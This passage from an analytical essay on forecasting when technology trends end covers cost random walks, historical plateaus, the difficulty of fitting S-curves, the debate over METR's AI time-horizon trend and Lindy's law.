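The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of $K$. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The shocks accumulate because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. If we fitted a straight line to the data instead, we would expect the cost to return to the line after a bad year.

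The forecast takes three steps:

1. Estimate the trend from the last $m$ yearly changes. Their average is $\hat r = (y_{t-m} - y_t)/m$, so only the first and last values matter.
2. Start from today's cost and extend the trend over a horizon of $\tau$ years, which gives $y_t - \hat r\,\tau$.
3. Work out the likely error. It has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\hat r - r) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

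The second part comes from future shocks. Each has variance $K^2$, so $\tau$ of them have variance $K^2\tau$. The first part comes from misjudging the trend. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying the mistake by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

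The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so uncertainty about the trend matters more than future shocks when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back.

With Farmer and Lafond's values for solar modules, $r = 0.10$ and $K = 0.15$, the central ten-year forecast is $\exp(-1) = 0.37$, or 37% of today's cost.

| | 10 years of data | 30 years of data | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
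| $\tau + \tau^2/m$ | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the error in log cost | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 95% range, as a share of today's cost | 10–137% | 13–108% | 15–93% |
| 95% range with correlated shocks | 6–211% | 9–156% | 11–129% |

Tripling the data narrows the range by less than one might hope, because no amount of history removes future shocks. (The table treats $K$ as known. Estimating it from only ten changes would widen the first column further.)

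The last row reflects a correction by Farmer and Lafond. They ran every possible hindcast based on five yearly changes, 6,391 in all, at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. The model matched the data once they assumed that 63% of each year's shock repeats in the following year, so that good years tend to follow good years. Estimates for individual technologies suggested a figure of about 25%, so the 63% may also reflect something else, such as slow changes in the trend.

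Some evidence suggested that progress was slower than the trends implied at horizons beyond 11 years, but few series were long enough to test this. Forecasts became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly changes they used from 4 to 16. Tests with up to 35 changes gave similar results, though only five series were long enough for a test with 35. If trends often changed direction, using older data would have made the forecasts worse.

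Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The typical shock, $K$, was roughly $0.02 + 0.76r$, which is about 40% for a technology whose costs fall by 50% a year and about 4% for one whose costs fall by 2%.

### When the trend itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's model keeps $r$ and $K$ constant, so it cannot represent a lasting break in a trend. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks, and they included those series in the hindcasts. The error margins therefore allow for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the 53 series. A forecaster who applies the margins elsewhere assumes that breaks there will be no larger or more frequent.

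For a technology like solar, the model's range already covers a plateau. If costs stayed level for ten years after 30 years on trend, the error would be 1.0 in log cost, or 1.4 standard deviations with correlated shocks, which would happen about one time in 11. For transistors, with Farmer and Lafond's values of $r = 0.50$ and $K = 0.24$, the chance of even five years without progress is only about 1 in 2,000. Yet TSMC's reported wafer prices suggest that the cost per transistor has been roughly level since 2020. The decline had slowed before then, so a forecaster who used only recent data would have been less surprised, but an error margin based on the earlier decades of faster decline would have been far too narrow.

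In a recent paper, *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues look directly for such breaks. They divide the spread of each technology into an early phase, a phase of accelerating growth and a phase of steady growth. Between the second and third phases, the cost reduction per doubling of production increased in 10 of 17 cases, but the yearly cost reduction increased in only 6 of 19.

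Sahal's relation $r = bg$ explains how both can happen. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 24% instead of 20%, $b$ rises from 0.32 to 0.40. But if the growth of cumulative production, $g$, also drops from 30% to 15% a year, costs fall by 6% a year instead of 9.7%. A maturing market therefore slows a Moore-type trend even if engineers learn more from each doubling. However, the sample is small, and nearly all of these cases are national. In the two global cases, the yearly rate of cost reduction increased.

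A break in a trend can also be an improvement. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* finds that costs began to fall faster per doubling for five of eight energy-related technologies, often alongside government programmes to promote their use.

### How often progress stops

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven metrics, of which eight are records and three are averages. Jeffrey Heninger judged from the charts which years progress stopped and restarted, without using a statistical test. He counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

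| Metric | Data | Plateaus (start and length) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 years* |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 years |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years* |
| Highest crewed flight | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years* |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years |
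| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 years |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5 years; 1960, 20 years (both slowdowns) |
| Light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years |
| Capacity of optical fibre over distance | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 years |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 years |

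\* Progress had not resumed when the data ended.

Progress resumed after 15 of the 18 plateaus. That count somewhat overstates the chances of recovery. The land speed data end in 1997, so they leave out the present plateau, which would make it 15 of 19. The only evidence that locomotives recovered is the last two years of the series. Energy kept rising during the two particle accelerator periods, only more slowly, so they weren't plateaus. The recorded lengths of unfinished plateaus are minimums, so the true average length is above 21 years.

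People who identify plateaus by eye can also disagree about them. AI Impacts dates the middle plateau in land speed from 1939, which makes it 24 years long. But the record rose again in 1947, and counting from then makes the plateau 16 years long. Someone with a different idea of what counts as "stopped" could easily change several other entries, which would change the base rate a forecaster might draw from this survey.

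AI Impacts lists possible causes without testing which of them applied:

- **Physical limits**, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine.
- **A design that has reached its best form.** Sahal called such basic designs "technological guideposts". Progress restarts when a new one appears.
- **Limits to the size** of the system that uses the technology.
- **Changes in prices.** Cheaper fuel, for example, gives farmers less reason to want efficient tractors.
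- **Research moving elsewhere**, as happened in several fields during the Second World War.
- **Regulation.**

Light intensity fits the second explanation. Lasers raised the maximum by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then it didn't rise for 19 years.

### Why costs look steadier than records

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. A product's cost depends on wages, materials, factory size and competition as well as design, and small changes in any of these can lower it every year. A record changes only when someone beats it, so if nobody pays for a taller tower, the height record stays the same even if builders learn to put up ordinary towers more cheaply. Similarly, air fares kept falling after airliner speeds had levelled off.

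Many of Farmer and Lafond's cost series are also short, with only 15 or 20 points. In the AI Impacts survey, one average period of progress and one average plateau together last 41 years, so a typical cost series is too short to contain both. The database also includes many chemicals from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The data on these chemicals stop just before oil prices quadrupled, which must have raised the cost of many products made from oil.

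Some plateaus are compatible with the random walk. Primary aluminium became cheaper by 2% a year with $K = 0.08$. Over 20 years the expected fall in log cost is 0.40, with a standard deviation of $0.08\sqrt{20} = 0.36$. Aluminium therefore has about a one in eight chance of being no cheaper after 20 years, even if the underlying trend never changes. Chance alone can make a slow and noisy technology appear to stop improving for decades, but not a fast one.

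The largest problem is how technologies get into the datasets. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find that had at least ten years of both cost and production figures with no gaps. A product that failed early rarely has such a record. Lafond and colleagues say that their database comes from experience curves in the literature "rather than from a representative sample". Researchers have more reason to publish such a curve when costs have fallen.

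Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 series because costs had not clearly fallen, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 13% a year. This was reasonable because they wanted to test forecasts for technologies that improve, but they chose which series to remove using the complete data. A forecaster early in the history of nuclear power could not have known that it belonged in the removed group, so the published errors are smaller than a forecaster of new technologies should expect.

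The cost studies probably make trends look too durable, but the AI Impacts survey probably has the opposite bias. Eight of its eleven series come from the group's search for sudden jumps in technology, and a metric that has just jumped may be more likely to pause afterwards. The difference in metrics matters more to a forecaster than these biases, because a steady trend in average cost is better evidence about future costs than a steady rise in a record is about future records.

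### Forecasts from experts

The hindcasts tested a formula, but most published forecasts rely on people's judgment. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel score the list.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and that Albright counted those averaging 2 or better as accurate. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The four highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The four lowest-rated included human hibernation and the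 use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They put the odds for a separate list of 25 less likely innovations at up to five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have put the main list higher still. Muehlhauser concludes that they were badly overconfident, but he points out that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody surveyed other experts in 1967 for comparison.

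Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computing and communication, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Steady trends such as Moore's law may have made computing easier to predict. But the list contained only forecasts that something would happen, so forecasters who are too optimistic about everything would score best in whichever field moves fastest, even if they understand it no better than the others.

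In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) supports this second reading. He argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much from new materials, transport and drugs, and too little only from electronics. Some of the predicted products, such as automated grocery stores, were technically possible but unwanted. We can use a cost trend to predict when such a store will become affordable, but not whether anyone will want to use it.

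Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. Experts in a technology were no more accurate about it than other people. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so assuming a plateau by default would not have helped. Forecasts of how a technology would affect society were clearly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

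*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is similarly critical of the lists of breakthroughs in MIT's *Technology Review*. It recommends tracking components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as lasers and integrated circuits, and working out which products they will make affordable. This is still extrapolation, but of a measurable component rather than a whole invention.

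## Can the data alone show that a trend is about to flatten?

The data alone usually can't reveal a coming plateau early enough to help. A forecaster can fit an S-curve to past data and read off its ceiling, seemingly without having to explain why the trend would end. But an S-curve hardly differs from an exponential until it is well on its way to the ceiling, and measurement errors can hide the difference for even longer.

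### How far an S-curve falls below its own exponential

A logistic curve starts out close to the exponential $E = L \exp(r(t - t_0))$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by $\exp(r(t - t_0))$ gives

$$y = \frac{E}{1 + E/L}$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{E - y}{E} = \frac{y}{L}$$

So the percentage by which the curve falls below its early exponential is exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential, and a doubling time of 12 months has lengthened to just over 13. At the inflection point, the curve is 50% below.

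If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, a single measurement can't reveal the gap until it reaches 50%. By then, the metric can double only once more before it reaches the ceiling. A warning would be more useful at a tenth of the ceiling, when 3.3 doublings remain.

Having more measurements helps less than one might expect, because the forecaster doesn't know the original exponential either. The growth rate has to come from the same data, and a slightly higher estimate of early growth can make up for a low ceiling. To see this, take an imaginary metric that starts at 10 and doubles every year without limit, and add measurement errors of up to about 20%:

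| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Measured | 11 | 17 | 42 | 97 | 131 | 305 | 740 | 1,160 |

The next table shows the best fit to the logarithms of the measured values for four assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Early doubling time | Typical error of the fit | Fitted value, year 7 | Forecast, year 10 |
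|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 months | 14% | 1,250 | 9,800 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 months | 14% | 1,200 | 5,300 |
| 5,000 | 11.6 months | 14% | 1,140 | 3,600 |
| 2,500 | 11.1 months | 16% | 1,030 | 2,200 |

All four curves fit about equally well, and a standard statistical test can't reject even the one with the lowest ceiling. Yet their forecasts for three years later differ by more than a factor of four.

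### A test on epidemics

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one could have forecast the peak of Spain's first wave of COVID-19, even though epidemics ought to be an easier case because epidemiologists know the mechanism that ends the growth.

They used a standard epidemic model and added a group of people confined at home. In this model, a strict enough lockdown makes cases peak and then fall. Under a weaker one, cases keep growing exponentially, only more slowly. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends downwards at first in both cases, so an early bend doesn't show whether cases will peak. With the team's median estimates for Spain, cases doubled every 1.7 days before the lockdown and would eventually have doubled every 31 days under it, which is a drastic slowdown but not a peak.

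Using data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. The 95% range of forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 26% chance happen often and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

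Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the growth phase of error-free artificial data and still got a wide range of possible futures, because different combinations of infection and confinement rates produce nearly the same early curve. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Even after the peak, the estimated date when cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

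Castro and colleagues also point out that simpler curves, such as the logistic and Gompertz, always level off. They can't represent growth that slows and then continues, as the growth of chips did after 1975. A forecaster who fits one to a slowdown will predict a plateau whatever the data look like.

### METR's time horizon

The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR, a non-profit research group, measures what AI systems can do without human help. Its best-known metric is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take human experts two hours. The human time indicates how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

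METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits its chance of success $p$ at a task that takes people a time $t$:

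$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This formula is an S-curve, but it describes how one AI's success varies with task length. The dispute is over how $h$ grows from one AI to the next.

A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

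METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against each AI's release date and fits a straight line. In January 2026 it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR gives these doubling times for AI models released up to November 2025:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using old scores for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

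For both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter in more recent periods. If the trend were approaching a ceiling, the doubling time should be getting longer.

The horizon of any single AI is much less certain than the trend. According to METR, the 95% confidence interval often extends a factor of two in either direction, so it can be wide enough to cover the entire gap between an exponential and an S-curve up to the inflection point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. An error of plausible size in all the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

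The choice of unit also affects the shape of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AIs and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially in human time, but a trend could bend in one unit without bending in the other.

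### A sigmoid that had already turned

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 AI models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

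A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes that August. The fit therefore implied that horizons would level off between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

According to Ge and colleagues, METR had fitted a sigmoid in 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues probably got a different result partly because they measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by 10% counts the same for every AI. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the largest values by far the most weight. A curve that misses GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by the full 5.4 minutes adds about as much to the total error as one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 3%. Castro and colleagues fitted logarithms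 because a linear scale would give later points too much weight.

The five AI models from 2025 therefore largely determined the sigmoid. Their horizons rose from 56 minutes in February to 173 in November. Plotted in minutes, they lie close to a straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. But they also tripled in 268 days, which is a doubling every 165 days, exactly METR's rate since 2023 on the same tasks.

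The trend may have slowed within the year. The doubling time was about 140 days up to the release of Grok 4 in July and 200 days afterwards. But the two rates would be the same if Grok 4's true horizon was 98 minutes instead of 109, which is within METR's confidence interval of 48 to 235 minutes.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Both misses are small compared with the uncertainty in the data, since the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 81 to 411 minutes. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. In addition, Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise the error they report, whereas METR fitted the exponential to logarithms. Both scores come from the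 same data used to fit the curves, so they are weak evidence of how well either curve predicts the next AI.

The imaginary metric from earlier in this section shows how misleading such a result can be. A sigmoid fitted to its eight points in raw units has a ceiling of about 1,500 and an inflection point around year 6, a year before the last measurement. Its mean squared error is about 750, compared with 2,700 for an exponential fitted to the logarithms. The sigmoid fits much better by this measure, even though the points came from an exponential, which has no ceiling. The main reason is that the last measurement happened to be 9% too low. If it had been 10% too high, the fitted ceiling would have been much higher.

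### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues knew that the data could not settle the question, so they added a theory of why growth might slow. They divide an AI's ability into two parts. One is the base model, a language model trained on large amounts of text. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches the AI to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first AI model to have this training. For a model with release date $d$, the horizon is

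$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ scale the two. If both parts follow sigmoids, the best fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over just as base models slowed down, and the combination looked like one exponential.

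This version had a mean squared error of 204. Replacing the sigmoids with flexible curves raised the error to 512, and replacing them with exponentials raised it to 2,875. Yet METR's own exponential, which is a special case of the exponential version with reasoning's contribution set to zero, had an error of only 340. The larger error must therefore come from the fitting procedure, which maximised the likelihood of success on individual tasks rather than the fit to the horizons in minutes. So these scores can't show that sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth.

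Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about $k$ sigmoids multiplied together, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance $\alpha$ of at least 2:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(x - i\alpha))}$$

Before the first inflection point, $f$ grows like $\exp(kx)$. Beyond the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

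The growth rates of the factors add, as with the sources of AI chip performance. Each sigmoid contributes a rate of 1 while it is far below its ceiling and almost nothing once it gets close. With three sigmoids, the total rate starts at 3 and falls to about 2, then 1, then 0 as they level off one by one.

The theorem is correct, but it fits METR's data less well than it might seem. It implies that growth slows steadily from the first inflection point onwards, so the line on a logarithmic chart should keep getting flatter, but METR's line had become steeper. A product of sigmoids can grow at a steady or rising rate only if new factors keep arriving, as reasoning did. Ge and colleagues accept this, and write that METR's extrapolation amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. Their own model contains no further breakthroughs, so it has to predict a plateau. They leave it to people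 who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough is coming.

They also call continued exponential growth plausible and present their curves as an alternative, not a rigorous forecast. They acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair, that nobody has validated the assumption that abilities multiply, and that progress has more than two sources. The later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they make the same disclaimer and also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

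METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that it has seen no evidence of slowing. Ge and colleagues dispute this, although METR's doubling times support it. The second is that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). The four curves fitted to the imaginary metric illustrate this problem. For the same reason, METR can't use the data to rule out a nearby ceiling.

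### What later AI models scored

Evidence against the sigmoid's ceiling existed before the paper came out. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. This estimate is slightly above the implied ceiling, but its confidence interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes values far below it.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This estimate comes from the new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the sigmoid's ceiling needs adjusting too. Doubling the new scores for o3 and GPT-5 puts the ceiling between four and seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that range, but the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, falls within it.

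Horizons at this level had also become harder to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for just five of these, and no task takes more than 30 hours. When an AI can do most of the tasks, its score depends heavily on the few it fails and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon would drop from 12 hours to about 7. If the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours despite the better performance, because the fitted curve would have become steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

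When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In November it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks, and AI abilities that software can check are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

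People who extended the exponential did better, but they also guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had gone higher to allow for recent acceleration. By early March she considered the forecast much too low.

### Did the method fail, or only the forecast?

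These results refute the single sigmoid as a forecast, since its ceiling was far too low. They are weaker evidence against the version with two sigmoids, because its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and the spring scores could not distinguish the two. METR's November results are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but they come from different tasks.

Neither outcome would refute the idea that AI ability is a product of S-curves, because its supporters can always add a third factor and say that a breakthrough arrived. To make the idea testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth to expect without one.

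One wrong forecast also can't show how often a method fails. A hindcast comparing sigmoids with exponentials could, but it would be weak with only about 15 state-of-the-art models over seven years, and the data include no plateau for the sigmoid to predict. A fairer test would include technologies that did level off, such as processor clock speed.

The better reason to distrust sigmoid fits is that, before the inflection point, very different ceilings fit the data almost equally well. A correct prediction of a plateau from such data would probably have been luck.

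### Calling the end too early or too late

Astral Codex Ten compares the sigmoid forecast with two older cases in which forecasters repeatedly expected a trend to flatten and it carried on. In one, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual additions of solar capacity levelling off, year after year, while they kept growing. The agency presents its projections as scenarios based on government policy, not as predictions, but they were a poor guide to what happened. Such errors add up quickly. If annual additions grow by 25% a year and a forecaster assumes they will stay level, the total added over ten years is about four times the forecast.

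The other case is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to ease soon, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. The UN was right that the decline must ease eventually, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, but it couldn't predict from that limit when this would happen. South Korea's rate may have stopped falling in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

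Astral Codex Ten chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show that predictions of flattening usually fail. Moore's 1975 forecast for chips and Platt's 1965 forecast for travel both came true, and both men had reasons that didn't come from the shape of the curve.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of extending a trend past its end. Anyone who extrapolated the aircraft speed record in 1965 would have made it. Looking for signs of flattening would not have prevented the error, because the curve was getting steeper just before the record stopped rising.

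## What should a forecaster look at besides the curve?

To judge when a trend will end, a forecaster needs some idea of what drives it and what could stop it. Forecasters who have no such idea still need a starting assumption, and a popular one is based only on the trend's age.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed it in May 2026 as the default for trends whose causes nobody understands. He dated the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, so by default he would expect it to continue for about seven more years. He gave a 22% chance that it would end within two years.

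His example is a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The formula behind the 22% comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who published it in 1993 and defended it in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007). Gott's premise is that there is usually nothing special about the moment when you happen to observe something, so you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. Let $f$ be the share of its life that has already passed, which can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Something of age $t$ then has a total life of $t/f$, and it ends within the next $s$ years if

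$$\frac{t}{f} - t \le s, \quad \text{which means} \quad f \ge \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The chance that $f$ is at least that large is

$$P = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

With $t = 7$ and $s = 2$, this is 2/9, or 22%.

The formula gives an even chance of lasting as long again, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite, because a few things last extremely long. Alexander's wording of the law, "on average", could also refer to the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long signals from alien civilisations might last, derives the version in which the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance of surviving another $s$ years is $(t/(t+s))^2$, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

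### Does the rule work?

Gott tested a 95% version of his rule, under which the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. He applied it to the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 article came out, and to the 313 world leaders then in power. By 2007, 40 of the shows had closed, all within the predicted range. The rule was right for 295 of the 312 leaders whose cases were settled, or 94.55%.

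In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that these successes are trivial. In any large group observed at a random moment, about half the members are in the first half of their lives, whatever their lifespans. It doesn't follow that a member of known age has an even chance of doubling it. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by colleagues and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that reached twice its age and lose $1,000 for each that didn't. He declined, although by his own rule he could expect to gain $3,000. All six dogs had died by 2008.

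Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. But a forecaster who knows a trend's age is in the same position as someone who knows a dog's age. Caves shows that once the age is known, the rule holds only for someone who already believed that lifespans have no typical scale (mathematically, that the probability of a total life $T$ is proportional to $1/T^2$). He accepts the rule when nobody can identify such a scale.

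Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula in a way that is more useful for trends. They suppose that an event has a constant but unknown chance of happening each year. The longer it fails to happen, the lower that chance probably is. If it hasn't happened in $t$ years, they estimate the chance that it won't happen in the next $s$ years as $t/(t+s)$. They warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observations cover only a short time.

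### A constant risk of ending

A forecaster can also start from how long past trends lasted. In the AI Impacts survey, periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, which suggests that about 5% of trends end each year. (Some of the periods were still going when the data ended, so 4% may be closer.) At 5% a year, the chance that a trend ends within two years is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, less than half of Alexander's figure.

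| Chance of ending within | Lindy's law, trend aged 7 | Constant 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 10% |
| 10 years | 59% | 40% |
| 20 years | 74% | 64% |
| 40 years | 85% | 87% |

Under Lindy's law, the yearly risk of a trend stalling is roughly one divided by its age. That is 14% for a seven-year-old trend, 5% at 20 years and 2% at 50. The law therefore gives a higher risk than the constant base rate for young trends and a lower risk for old ones. By 1965, the aircraft speed record had been rising for 55 years. Its chance of stalling within the next ten years was 15% under Lindy's law and 40% under the base rate.

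### Objections to using age alone

A trend's age depends on when you think it began. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary start for AI. If the trend began when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in 2012, the two-year risk falls to about 13%. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the risk was 54% when he wrote. The end of a trend is just as hard to define. Moore's law changed pace in 1975, after 16 years, which counts as an ending only if the forecaster is interested in slowdowns as well as plateaus.

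People also don't choose trends at random. Gott wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. Forecasters tend to notice a trend when it has just done something dramatic or has lasted unusually long. A sample of only the longest-running trends is biased in the same way as a sample of only the oldest dogs.

The most serious objection is that a forecaster who looks only at age throws away everything else. Gott's figures for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the 1993 article appeared, show how much that can cost:

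| Evidence used | 95% range for days left in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional rules, with past rates of death, resignation and re-election | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left after 2,795 days. All three ranges included that number, but the last rules out both an exit within months and a third term. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance". He asks anyone who expects AI to level off soon either to present a model or to explain why their default isn't Lindy's law. This is fair, but people who expect the trend to continue should also use what they know about its causes.

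### Five questions about the mechanism

The histories of computing and transport suggest five things to check.

1. **How far is the metric from a physical limit?** At a growth rate $r$, a metric at level $y$ reaches a limit $L$ after $\ln(L/y)/r$ years. It helps to calculate this both for laws of nature, such as the size of an atom, and for the limits of the present design.
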